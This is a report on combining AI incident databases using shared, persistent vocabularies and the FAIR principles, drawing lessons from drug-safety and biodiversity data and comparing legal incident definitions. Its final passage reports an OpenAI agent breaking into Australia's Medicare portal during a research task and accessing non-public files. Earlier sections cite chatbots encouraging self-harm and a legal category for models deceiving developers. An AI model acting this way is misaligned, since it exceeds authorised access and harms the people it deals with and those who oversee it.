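# Merging AI incident databases with persistent, machine-readable vocabularies

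## AI incident databases and the FAIR principles

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in causing harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist or a court filing citing precedents that a chatbot made up. Volunteers, intergovernmental bodies, companies and regulators record these incidents so that others can learn from them, much as investigators do with air accidents. Each record keeper has its own definition of an incident (some count near misses, some do not) and its own fields and categories, so combining the records requires translating between them. People who manage environmental and biomedical data have a well-tried way of doing this. They follow a set of rules called the FAIR principles and publish their categories as defined terms with permanent, machine-readable references.

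AI incident databases can give very different counts of the same kind of incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in one public database, the AI Incident Database (AIID), and 77 in another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).

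Of the 12 entries in AIID, six were cases of individual people, three were safety tests in which testers had drawn harmful answers out of a chatbot, and three were what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives (stories about a general pattern, such as a professional body's warning). AIM had 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composites.

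Both numbers are also tiny next to the likely total. The same researchers extrapolated from figures OpenAI has published about ChatGPT and estimated that there were about four million such conversations in 2025. That estimate rests on some generous assumptions, such as that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's, but even if it is a hundred times too high, both numbers are still small by comparison. The databases hold only the events that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and wrote about, so merging them can give a better count of those events but can't recover the rest.

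### The main collections

AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and opened to the public in 2020. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide what to do with it. A record is a database's entry for an event and may draw on several reports, each a single account of that event. AIID had 6,173 reports as of May, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk by the Collaborative's executive director (McGregor, 2026). By the end of July, the numbering of records had reached Incident 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). These figures give roughly four reports per record.

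In the current version of the editors' detailed manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors add a later lawsuit or regulator's inquiry to the existing record as a further report. This care takes time, and coverage depends on who looks for incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

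Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to work backwards through the local press, and as a result more than a dozen of the 148 records added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A count by country would still put Kosovo near the top for those months, even after a merger with every other database.

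Unlike AIID, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) uses software to collect and classify its entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, started it in 2023. The software takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant material. In early December 2026, AIM listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, some 850 more than at the end of October. It records incidents at a much higher rate than AIID. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 362 AIID incidents for all of 2025 and 435 AIM incidents for January 2026 alone.

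Part of the difference reflects real coverage, since AIM covers news in many languages and AIID leans towards English-language media. Another part is an artefact of AIM's software, which groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first ones may start a second entry for the same event. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns the pirated books on which Anthropic trained its Claude models and the resulting $1.5 billion settlement, which Anthropic had agreed to in 2025. The new entry mentions a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books. Another entry of the same date records Elon Musk's warning that AI might wipe out humanity. AIM classes it as a hazard, as its definition requires, but a user who forgets to filter out hazards will count it as an incident.

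The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is an independent collection that also accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that the repository's definition covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. It is broader than AIID in including controversies, but narrower in requiring events to be sudden.

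The MIT AI Incident Tracker is often mentioned alongside these three, but it draws its records from AIID instead of collecting its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker has used a language model to classify 1,600 AIID records so far by attributes such as cause, risk and severity of harm. This gives the records a consistent structure they otherwise lack. Adding the tracker's totals to AIID's would count the same events twice.

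Regulators have begun to set up their own channels for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems to national authorities, and serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These reports could contain information that journalists never see. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two state laws do not require public disclosure, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or share the EU reports.

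McGregor counts about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents, and dozens more whose work overlaps with theirs, including keepers of software-vulnerability databases, child-safety groups, and the centres through which companies in one industry exchange security warnings. He concludes that there should be many databases for many purposes, all sharing their data. The OECD's *AI Incidents* sets a compatible aim of making reporting and monitoring consistent and interoperable across the world. If both are right, the practical task is to make separate databases work together rather than build a single global one.

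### From a field to a persistent term

Five ideas from data management recur in this work, and people often confuse them. A single field can illustrate the differences. On 1 December 2026, AIM listed a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico over sexual images, including images of children, that the chatbot Grok had allegedly generated. The entry's "harm types" field has two values, "Human or fundamental rights" and "Psychological".

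A database's *schema* is the list of fields in a record and the kind of value each may take. AIM's schema has a field for harm types, which can hold more than one value. AIID's core fields instead cover who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm and which systems were involved. AIID also hosts several outside schemes for classifying the kind of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Even if both databases defined "psychological harm" the same way, a search for it across them could miss AIID incidents because many AIID records have no value for harm type.

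A *controlled vocabulary* is a fixed list of defined terms that a field's values must come from. AIM's list of harm types includes "Psychological", "Reputational", "Economic/Property" and "Other". Without such a list, one editor might write "emotional distress" and another "trauma", and a computer would treat them as unrelated.

A vocabulary whose terms are arranged in broader and narrower categories is a *taxonomy*. AIM's label "Physical (death)" suggests one, with death as a narrower category within physical harm. If the taxonomy makes that relation explicit, a search for physical harm also finds the deaths. An *ontology* goes further by formally modelling kinds of things and the relations between them, so that software can reason over it. An ontology of incidents might state that a harm affects somebody, that some events cause harm, and that others, called hazards, only threaten it. Software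 could then infer that the "Physical (death)" label on Musk's warning refers to a death that has not occurred, and exclude it from a count of fatalities.

Category labels that work inside one database can be useless outside it. The OECD's website, for example, lists "Psychological" as plain text. If the OECD renamed or split that category, any database that had copied the word would have a label that no longer matched the OECD's. A *persistent identifier* addresses this problem. It is a globally unique reference, usually a web address, that leads to the term's definition and that its maintainer promises never to reassign or let lapse. Two databases that store the same identifier are using the same term, even if they display it in different words or languages.

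Persistence depends on an organisation's commitment to maintain its identifiers and its ability to keep doing so. AIID's editors already maintain their incident numbers this way. When they find that two numbers refer to the same event, they retire one and redirect it to the other so that old references still work.

People can use the same identifiers and still interpret an event differently. Even experts with the same instructions disagree about coding, which means assigning terms to a record. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently coded ten AIID incidents using the same vocabulary. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents is a very small sample, so these figures could easily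 change in a larger study.

### The FAIR principles

In 2016 Mark Wilkinson and more than fifty colleagues published *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The group was concerned that scientists were producing more data than people could search or combine by hand, so they framed the principles around what software can do without human help. The fifteen principles apply to both data and metadata. Metadata describe other data. An incident report's metadata, for example, include its date, its keeper and the conditions for reading it. Seven of the principles bear directly on merging incident databases.

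| Principle | Requirement | What it would mean for incident records |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Data and metadata have a globally unique and persistent identifier. | Every record has a permanent reference, and so does every category term. |
| A1.2 | The protocol for retrieving data allows for authentication and authorisation where necessary. | A regulator can restrict a report to approved readers. |
| A2 | Metadata remain accessible even when the data are no longer available. | If a keeper withdraws a report or shuts down, a description of what existed survives. |
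| I1 | Data and metadata use a formal, accessible, shared and broadly applicable language for knowledge representation. | Software can read records from any database without a custom program for each. |
| I2 | Data and metadata use vocabularies that follow the FAIR principles. | "Psychological harm" has its own identifier and a public definition. |
| I3 | Data and metadata include qualified references to other data and metadata. | A link between two records states what kind of link it is. |
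| R1.3 | Data and metadata meet domain-relevant community standards. | Records follow a reporting format that the field has agreed on. |

I2 applies the other FAIR principles to the vocabulary itself, which turns a list of categories into shared infrastructure. The terms need identifiers, and somebody has to keep them findable and retrievable, so a spreadsheet of harm types on one project's website does not satisfy I2, however good the categories are.

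Principle I3, which calls for links between records to state their meaning, matters a good deal for incident data. AIID's page for a company lists every other organisation, person or product that appears in the same incidents, which for a large company can mean hundreds of names. Atherton and McGregor caution that these associations show only a shared context, and that nobody should infer ownership or partnership from them. The editors also maintain a much smaller set of explicit relations with stated meanings. Links between databases need stated meanings too. A bare link from an AIM entry to an AIID record could mean that both describe the same event or that they describe similar events, and a program needs that distinction to merge records correctly.

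FAIR data need not be open. Principle A1.2 allows restricted access, and "accessible" means that a user or a program can find out how to get the data and on what terms, even if most people would be refused access. A confidential report to a regulator could be fully FAIR if it had an identifier, a public description and a clear procedure for requesting access. Open data can also fall well short of FAIR. Anyone can read AIM for free, but Mengesha and colleagues could not download it in bulk for their analysis. The site let them save up to 100 results at a time, so they varied the dates, downloaded the results in batches and combined them.

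The FAIR principles also don't require a database to cover the world evenly or to list each event only once, and a reliable count depends on both. If AIM gave each of its 19,565 entries a permanent identifier, the duplicates would remain, each with its own identifier.

### Three forms of aggregation

"Combining the databases" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in difficulty. The self-harm example serves for all of them.

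The weakest form is *joint search*, which means querying several databases from one place. A user would type the question once and get back 12 entries from AIID and 77 from AIM to read and sort. Duplicates and loosely matched categories are tolerable here because the user can see them. Shared terms would make the search more reliable, especially across languages, but they are not strictly necessary. A language model can read the entries and pick out the relevant ones, which is how Mengesha and colleagues went through AIID.

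*Pooled counts*, the middle form, add up records from several databases by category. Nobody reads the individual entries at this stage, so errors in them go unnoticed. Adding 12 and 77 gives 89, but that total mixes individual cases with safety tests and trend stories, and it counts some events several times. The entries also differ in how much harm they represent. When the researchers had a language model estimate how many harmful conversations the 12 AIID entries covered, it gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025, almost all from two composite narratives.

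Pooled counts are meaningful only if the databases use the same categories or have a *mapping* between them. A mapping records how a term in one vocabulary relates to a term in another, for instance that it is an exact match or that it is broader. Mapping can be awkward even when the subject matter is the same. AIID lists "Privacy" among the interests that editors can enter as the harmed party, while AIM includes breaches of privacy in the harm type "Human or fundamental rights", which also covers many other harms. Persistent identifiers give mappings a stable way to refer to terms, but the databases also need to agree on what counts as one incident, and their coders need to apply the terms consistently.

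The strongest form is *record-level merging*, which produces one entry per event and combines the information all the databases hold about it. This requires *record linkage*, deciding whether records in different databases describe the same event. After cleaning, AIID had six individual cases for 2025 and AIM had three. If all three of AIM's are also in AIID, the two databases together contain six distinct cases; if none is, they contain nine. These totals assume that both lists count the same kinds of cases, and AIID's six include cases of suicidal ideation. A perfect shared vocabulary would label all nine records correctly but would not show which of them describe the same event. Names, places, dates and source articles can show this if the databases record them in comparable ways.

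AI incident databases often give different dates for the same incident. AIID's editors date a record by when the harmful event happened and use the publication date only as a last resort, whereas AIM's entry on the pirated books is dated December 2026. A program that matched records by date would fail to link that entry to AIID's record of the same incident. Once records are linked, someone also has to decide which date, description and account of the cause to use in the merged entry, and keep track of where each came from.

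The three forms have different requirements, so whether a shared vocabulary would let us merge the databases depends on the form. Each relies on persistent terms to a different degree, and may also need agreement on what counts as an event, common fields, consistent coding, record linkage, or a regulator's willingness to release any data.

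## How drug-safety and biodiversity records are merged

Drug regulators and biologists already combine records from most of the world's countries. Regulators pool reports of suspected side effects in VigiBase, a database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization (WHO). Museums, universities and amateur naturalists share observations of living things through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF). Both systems depend on shared vocabularies, but they differ in who must contribute, who pays and who may use the vocabulary. Comparing the two systems helps show how much a shared vocabulary achieves by itself.

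### From a pharmacy to VigiBase

VigiBase dates from 1968. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted about 42.4 million reports in it at the end of 2025. The reports come from over 160 countries, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database. About four in five concern medicines and the rest vaccines.

Suppose a pharmacist in Belize learns that a customer felt queasy after starting a new blood-pressure tablet. The pharmacist tells the national drug-safety centre, which enters the report in VigiFlow, a program the Uppsala centre provides to members of the WHO's monitoring scheme. From there the report goes to VigiBase. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, members should send their reports at least every quarter, in a format compatible with the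 international E2B standard.

E2B comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. ICH endorsed the first version in 1997. The current version, E2B(R3), is both a schema and a message format. It specifies the fields of a report and how to write them so that one database can send the report directly to another.

ICH's *Implementation Guide for Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* (2016) requires a valid report to have only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one adverse event and at least one suspect drug. A single detail, such as the patient's age or sex, is enough to make the patient "identifiable". Many other fields are optional and often stay empty. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 76.6% of VigiBase reports, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, included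 the patient's age and only 5.8% included weight.

E2B uses existing vocabularies for many fields, such as the standard international codes for countries, languages and units of measurement. A report records the reaction both in the reporter's own words and as a code from MedDRA, a medical vocabulary. Because the original words stay in the report, someone can check the code later or choose a better one. For some fields, a sender who has no value to give can state whether it is unknown, not applicable or protected by privacy law.

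### The worldwide case number

Each E2B report carries two case numbers. The current sender assigns the first, which has three parts: a country code, an abbreviation for the sender and the sender's number for the case. The Belizean report's number might be BZ-MOHW-123. The second is the worldwide case number, which starts out as a copy of the first. An organisation that passes the report on replaces the first number with its own but must never change the worldwide number. It must also list the numbers that earlier senders used, and it may not alter or drop medical information unless it has learned something new about the case.

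If a regulator receives the report by two routes, it can tell from the matching worldwide numbers that both copies concern the same case. Follow-ups and corrections keep the same number. One case can therefore have several reports. The EudraVigilance database of the EU's medicines regulator, EMA, has about 31.2 million reports on some 17.9 million cases, so counting each report as a case would overstate the total by about three quarters.

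The worldwide number can't connect reports that began separately. If the pharmacist also told the tablet's manufacturer, the company could create its own electronic report with a different worldwide number. Such pairs are found by comparing the drug, reaction, dates and patient. Panajotovikj and Mestres used this method to reduce VigiBase's 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million. They found that about 11.1 million of the remaining reports were also in the main US database, so adding the two databases together would count them twice.

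AI incident databases are usually in this harder situation. AIID and AIM each start from news articles and create their own entries, so neither has an earlier number to preserve. A worldwide number would be more useful where one organisation copies or forwards another's record. For example, anyone combining AIID with the MIT AI Incident Tracker could remove the duplicates just by matching AIID's incident numbers. The same would apply if a regulator forwarded a company's report to a regulator in another country.

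E2B is less thorough about other kinds of links. A report can refer to a second report that readers should consider alongside it, for instance when a mother and her baby both had reactions. The reason for the link goes into a free-text comment, so a program can't easily tell a mother-and-child pair from several reports about one patient. This is why, under FAIR principle I3, the type of link should be explicit.

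### How MedDRA organises reactions

MedDRA stands for Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It is a taxonomy with five levels, and the customer's complaint fits into it as follows:

| Level | Term |
|---|---|
| System Organ Class | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High Level Group Term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| High Level Term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred Term | Nausea |
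| Lowest Level Term | Feeling queasy |

Coders choose a Lowest Level Term, which stays close to what the reporter wrote. Analysts usually count Preferred Terms, so "feeling queasy" and "nauseated" both add to the total for nausea. Each term keeps the same eight-digit code across translations, and MedDRA is available in 24 languages, according to GMP Publishing. An E2B message also includes an internationally registered identifier for MedDRA, so that software can distinguish its codes from those of other vocabularies.

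MedDRA places some reactions in more than one branch. Influenza is under both infections and respiratory disorders, but MedDRA designates infections as its primary class, so a table of reports by organ class counts it once. AIM has no equivalent rule for its harm types. Its entry on New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok has two harm types, so a table that adds up entries by harm type would count it twice.

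MedDRA's structure doesn't guarantee that two coders will choose the same term. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* examines this problem for one group of lung diseases.

A new version of the vocabulary comes out every six months. Subscribers propose changes, and physicians at its maintenance organisation review them. For version 29.0, released in March 2026, the maintainers approved 1,042 of the 1,380 requests they processed, according to RegIntelHub (2026). A single report may use only one version. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) advises organisations that exchange reports to coordinate the date they switch to a new version.

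When the maintainers retire a term, they mark it as non-current instead of deleting it, so coders can no longer choose it but can still look it up in old reports. Oracle's *Code an adverse event term*, a manual for drug-safety software, lists reasons for retiring a term, such as vagueness, ambiguity or a misspelling. ICH treats E2B's short code lists in much the same way. Its *Appendix I (G) to the Implementation Guide* records the addition of a flag to every list to show which codes are current.

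Retired terms can still cause errors if software ignores the flag. "High", "Cap" and "Hot" are non-current MedDRA terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that such terms produced false matches when a program searched the text of drug labels for adverse events, so it removed them from the search. Changes to current terms can also affect counts. Version 29.0 included 255 changes to Preferred Terms in MedDRA's ready-made searches, which group the terms relevant to a topic. Someone who runs the same search before and after an upgrade may therefore get a different total from the same reports. An AI incident database that revised its harm categories would have the same problem, and readers could mistake the change in totals for a trend unless the database gave the category version with each count.

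### Who pays for MedDRA and who requires it

According to the US National Library of Medicine, the pharmaceutical industry's international federation owns MedDRA as a trustee for ICH. A separate Maintenance and Support Services Organization maintains and distributes it. Regulators use it for free, while companies pay a subscription based on their annual revenue. In 2017, RAPS, a regulatory-affairs society, reported that over 5,000 organisations subscribed. By 2025 there were over 9,000 subscribers in 141 countries. ICH has used this growth to spread the cost and lower its fees.

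Law Insider's *Informace o sdílení dat MedDRA*, a Czech version of MedDRA's data-sharing rules, sets out a restrictive licence. Subscribers get access for one year at a time and must remove MedDRA from their computer systems if they don't renew. They may exchange MedDRA data freely with each other but may not publish the dictionary or pass it to outsiders. This works in an industry where nearly everyone who exchanges reports already subscribes. It would suit AIID badly, because members of the public submit reports to it and need to be able to read its categories.

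Companies pay for MedDRA largely because regulators require it. E2B(R3) calls for MedDRA codes in fields including reactions, medical history and causes of death, and Europe's EudraVigilance also uses MedDRA. In the United States, FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) requires companies that send reports directly from their own systems to use E2B(R3) from 1 October 2026. Companies without that capability can use a web portal instead.

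The change took a long time, even with legal force behind it. ICH had finished the main E2B(R3) document by April 2013, more than thirteen years before the FDA's deadline. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, which used a copy of VigiBase from January 2023, describes the database as storing reports in the previous version, E2B(R2). The version affects what analysts can count, because E2B(R2) records seriousness for the case as a whole and E2B(R3) records it for each reaction. If an old report lists both a rash and liver failure, converting it to the new format can't recover which of them made the case serious.

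### Species records and Darwin Core

GBIF collects occurrence records, which are evidence that an organism was at a particular place and time. A record might come from a beetle in a museum drawer or a birdwatcher's phone. In 2025, GBIF had more than 3 billion records from about 2,300 institutions, which keep their own databases and publish copies of their data through GBIF. In the UK, 209 publishers had shared 2,371 datasets by November 2025, according to *Advancing Biodiversity Data Sharing in GBIF* (Ingenloff, 2025).

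Most of these datasets use Darwin Core, a set of defined terms for things such as an organism's scientific name, the date and the location. The organisation Biodiversity Information Standards (TDWG) maintains it. Darwin Core mainly supplies fields, whereas MedDRA supplies the values that go in a field. Each Darwin Core term has its own web address, so a museum can link its "where found" column to the term for locality. Software will then treat that column like the equivalent column from any other museum.

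Web addresses also let publishers combine terms from different vocabularies. One Colombian dataset on GBIF describes vegetation in the north of the Serranía de los Yariguíes, a mountain range. It uses Darwin Core's terms for 40 sampling events and 5,190 occurrences, and adds 20,808 rows of measurements under a term created by the Ocean Biodiversity Information System, a marine database. The publisher didn't have to invent a term or wait for TDWG to add one.

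After a dataset arrives, GBIF's software converts some values, including countries, to entries from fixed lists. According to GBIF's technical documentation, it also flags values that look wrong or that it has altered, and users can filter their searches by these flags. AI incident databases could work the same way. AIID and AIM would keep their own fields and editorial rules, and each would publish a copy of its records with the fields linked to common terms. That would be much easier than persuading them to adopt the same software or the same definition of an incident.

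The weakness of this approach is that publishers can leave a lot out. In a training talk, GBIF warns users that only 9% of records give the organism's life stage and that some dates give only the year. Basic Darwin Core records also contain little information about search effort, so if a valley has no records of a certain frog, the frog may be absent or nobody may have visited. TDWG has been extending the standard to describe surveys more fully. The latest additions, which TDWG announced in May in *Darwin Core additions ratified* (2026), followed years of work and a six-month public review.

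### When one name covers different animals

Species often have more than one scientific name. The cougar is *Puma concolor* today, but older records list it as *Felis concolor*. GBIF matches names against a reference taxonomy of accepted names and their synonyms, so software can combine the old cougar records with the new ones. GBIF switched to the Catalogue of Life as its reference taxonomy in June 2026, according to *Big Week In Biodiversity Informatics* (Du Clos, 2026).

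The opposite problem, in which one name has several meanings, is harder to solve. A *taxon concept* is the group of organisms that an authority includes under a name, and two authorities can use the same name for different groups. Until 2021, for example, the Red List of threatened species treated all African elephants as one species, *Loxodonta africana*. It now uses that name only for savanna elephants and calls forest elephants *Loxodonta cyclotis*.

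Suppose a museum follows the old definition and has 100 records of *L. africana*, of which 70 are savanna elephants and 30 are forest elephants. A newer survey follows the current definition and has 50 records of *L. africana* and 40 of *L. cyclotis*. These made-up figures show what happens if software merges the records by name.

| Species under the current definition | Museum's label count | Survey's label count | Merged by name | Correct count |
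|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Savanna elephant (*L. africana*) | 100 | 50 | 150 | 120 |
| Forest elephant (*L. cyclotis*) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The merged data overstate the number of savanna elephants by 25% and miss 43% of the forest elephants. The total of 190 is correct, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error. A spelling check would miss it too, because *L. africana* is a valid name under both definitions.

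Darwin Core has a field for the authority whose definition a record follows. If the museum had filled it in, software could at least detect that its *L. africana* is broader than the survey's. Splitting the 100 records would still require evidence such as where each elephant was. An elephant deep in the Congo Basin rainforest is probably a forest elephant, but a record that gives only the country may be impossible to assign. For those records, the safe option is to count African elephants as a single group.

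Merging can miscount categories of AI harm in the same way. If one database counts harassment as psychological harm and another counts it as a violation of rights, merging by the label "psychological" will give the wrong count for both categories, even though the total number of records looks correct. A persistent identifier prevents this only if it refers to a particular definition. Giving the word "psychological" a permanent web address and letting each database interpret it would lead to the same error as in the elephant example.

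### What the vocabularies needed to succeed

The best evidence for MedDRA's contribution comes from comparing databases that were built separately. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 MedDRA Preferred Terms in use across VigiBase, two US databases and Japan's national database. Of these, 9,496 appeared in all four databases and 985 in only one. Some of this overlap exists because VigiBase contains copies of many US reports. But more than 92% of Japan's reports appeared in none of the other three databases, so copying can't explain why Japan's database uses the same terms. Because the terms are shared, researchers can compare Japanese and American reports of nausea without first working out how two national lists correspond.

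A shared vocabulary has not made the reports comparable, however. Among reports with a known reporter type, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, physicians sent 70.5% of the Japanese reports, while consumers sent 53.4% of those in the main US database. Africa accounts for 1.6% of VigiBase's reports with a known region. Panajotovikj and Mestres caution that such differences reflect how the reporting systems work and shouldn't be read as differences in how often drugs cause harm. Atherton gives a similar warning about a much smaller set of reports, the cluster of AIID records from Kosovo.

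Getting more countries to report takes practical help. Belize joined the WHO programme as an associate member in 2020 and became a full member in 2026. In the meantime, the Pan American Health Organization trained health workers and improved data exchange there, according to its article *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026). The Uppsala centre has about 200 staff and provides software and training to member countries. GBIF relies on government funding and trains the national bodies that help local institutions publish their data.

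Legal requirements probably explain much of the difference in how consistently contributors to the two systems fill in their records. A drug company that ignores the required format risks breaking reporting rules, whereas a museum that leaves out an organism's life stage usually faces no penalty. GBIF shows that a field can collect billions of records without a general legal duty to report, though research funders and others do apply some pressure by increasingly requiring scientists to make their data FAIR.

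Central organisations also helped settle which vocabulary to use. The WHO programme had its own list of reactions, WHO-ART, before it moved to MedDRA, and in 2017 the Uppsala centre was still helping countries switch. AI incident databases now have several competing sets of categories. Publishing another, even with excellent identifiers, is unlikely to end that competition unless a regulator or major database adopts it and somebody pays to convert the old records.

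### Where the comparison with AI incidents weakens

Drugs and species are usually in a catalogue before anyone reports them. A regulator approves a medicine under a particular name, with known ingredients and a known manufacturer, so a side-effect report can refer to an existing entry. Biologists describe a species from specimens, and later observers can consult that description.

Identifying the product took a lot of work even in medicine. The international product identifiers meant for E2B(R3) were not yet available when ICH published its guide in 2016, so each region could supply its own codes. VigiBase uses a separate dictionary, WHODrug, to recognise the same medicine under different brand names.

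AI systems have no comparable universal catalogue. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but that would cover only some of the systems in one market. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. "ChatGPT" has referred to many models since 2022, so two incidents recorded under that name may involve different systems. Products with different names, such as a tutoring app and a customer-service chatbot, may also run on the same model. The person who was harmed often cannot find out which model was involved, and the company that deployed it may have added its own instructions and tools.

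A shared vocabulary is therefore easier to build for harms than for AI systems. Death, injury and financial loss were familiar categories before AI, and incident databases could define and maintain terms for them much as MedDRA does for reactions. To identify AI systems, somebody would first have to keep a public list of models and versions, and developers would have to disclose which version was running when the harm occurred.

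## Deciding which events count as incidents

Drug regulators have agreed on the minimum information a valid report must contain, but AI incident databases and AI laws have no such common minimum. Anyone who wants to merge their records therefore has to start by comparing which events each one counts as incidents. Even if two databases use the same harm categories and persistent identifiers, their totals won't be comparable if one accepts near misses and the other accepts only serious harm.

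### The definitions compared

Sidhu and colleagues set out most of the definitions in the table below. The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). ISO/IEC 25870 is a planned international standard on the contents of an incident report, with a target date of October 2027. Garris presents the working draft in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. New York's deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

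| Definition | Do near misses count? | Harms that qualify | Who must report, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | Yes | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment | Nobody |
| OECD: incident | No | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Nobody |
| OECD: hazard | Yes | The same harms, if the event could plausibly lead to them | Nobody |
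| AIAAIC: incident | Yes | Actual or potential harm from a sudden event that becomes public | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 25870 draft: incident | Yes | Any harm that the event causes or can cause | The draft leaves this open |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | No | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
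| California's SB 53: critical safety incident | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incident | As in California | As in California | Large frontier developers, from January 2027: 72 hours |

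The OECD's list is wider than it looks. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property, and they include harm from developing a system as well as from using it. California's list is much narrower. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a risk counts as "catastrophic" there only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion in damage, before the legislature adopted California's definition.

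The EU's wording is the hardest to apply. The Act defines a serious incident as a kind of "incident or malfunctioning" but never defines "incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of the other terms are undefined or vague. The fundamental-rights category is especially awkward because a company that infringes an obligation protecting those rights has had a serious incident even if nobody can identify further damage. Gomez and colleagues observe that someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringing each one means, and work out how an infringement would show up in a developer's data.

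### When the EU duty applies

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date set by *Article 113*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that date for Article 73 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty probably binds almost nobody.

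Even then, most systems already on the market will stay outside the Act until their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. EU reports could therefore increase for several years simply because the reporting duty covers more systems, and in a merged database that increase would look like a rise in harm.

*Article 73* also lets some providers that already report under equivalent EU rules notify only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act, so a death might appear in another regulator's files but not among the AI Act reports. Under the July amendments, providers of some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, will report to the EU's AI Office. The Office passes the information to a national authority, so the same event will appear in two official files.

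The separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. They must report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but there is no fixed deadline in days.

The law gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission announced a draft that September in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) and invited comments until 7 November. In late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that the final version had not come out. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour among the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction.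 Each becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms in the table.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that it may have compromised three other government systems.

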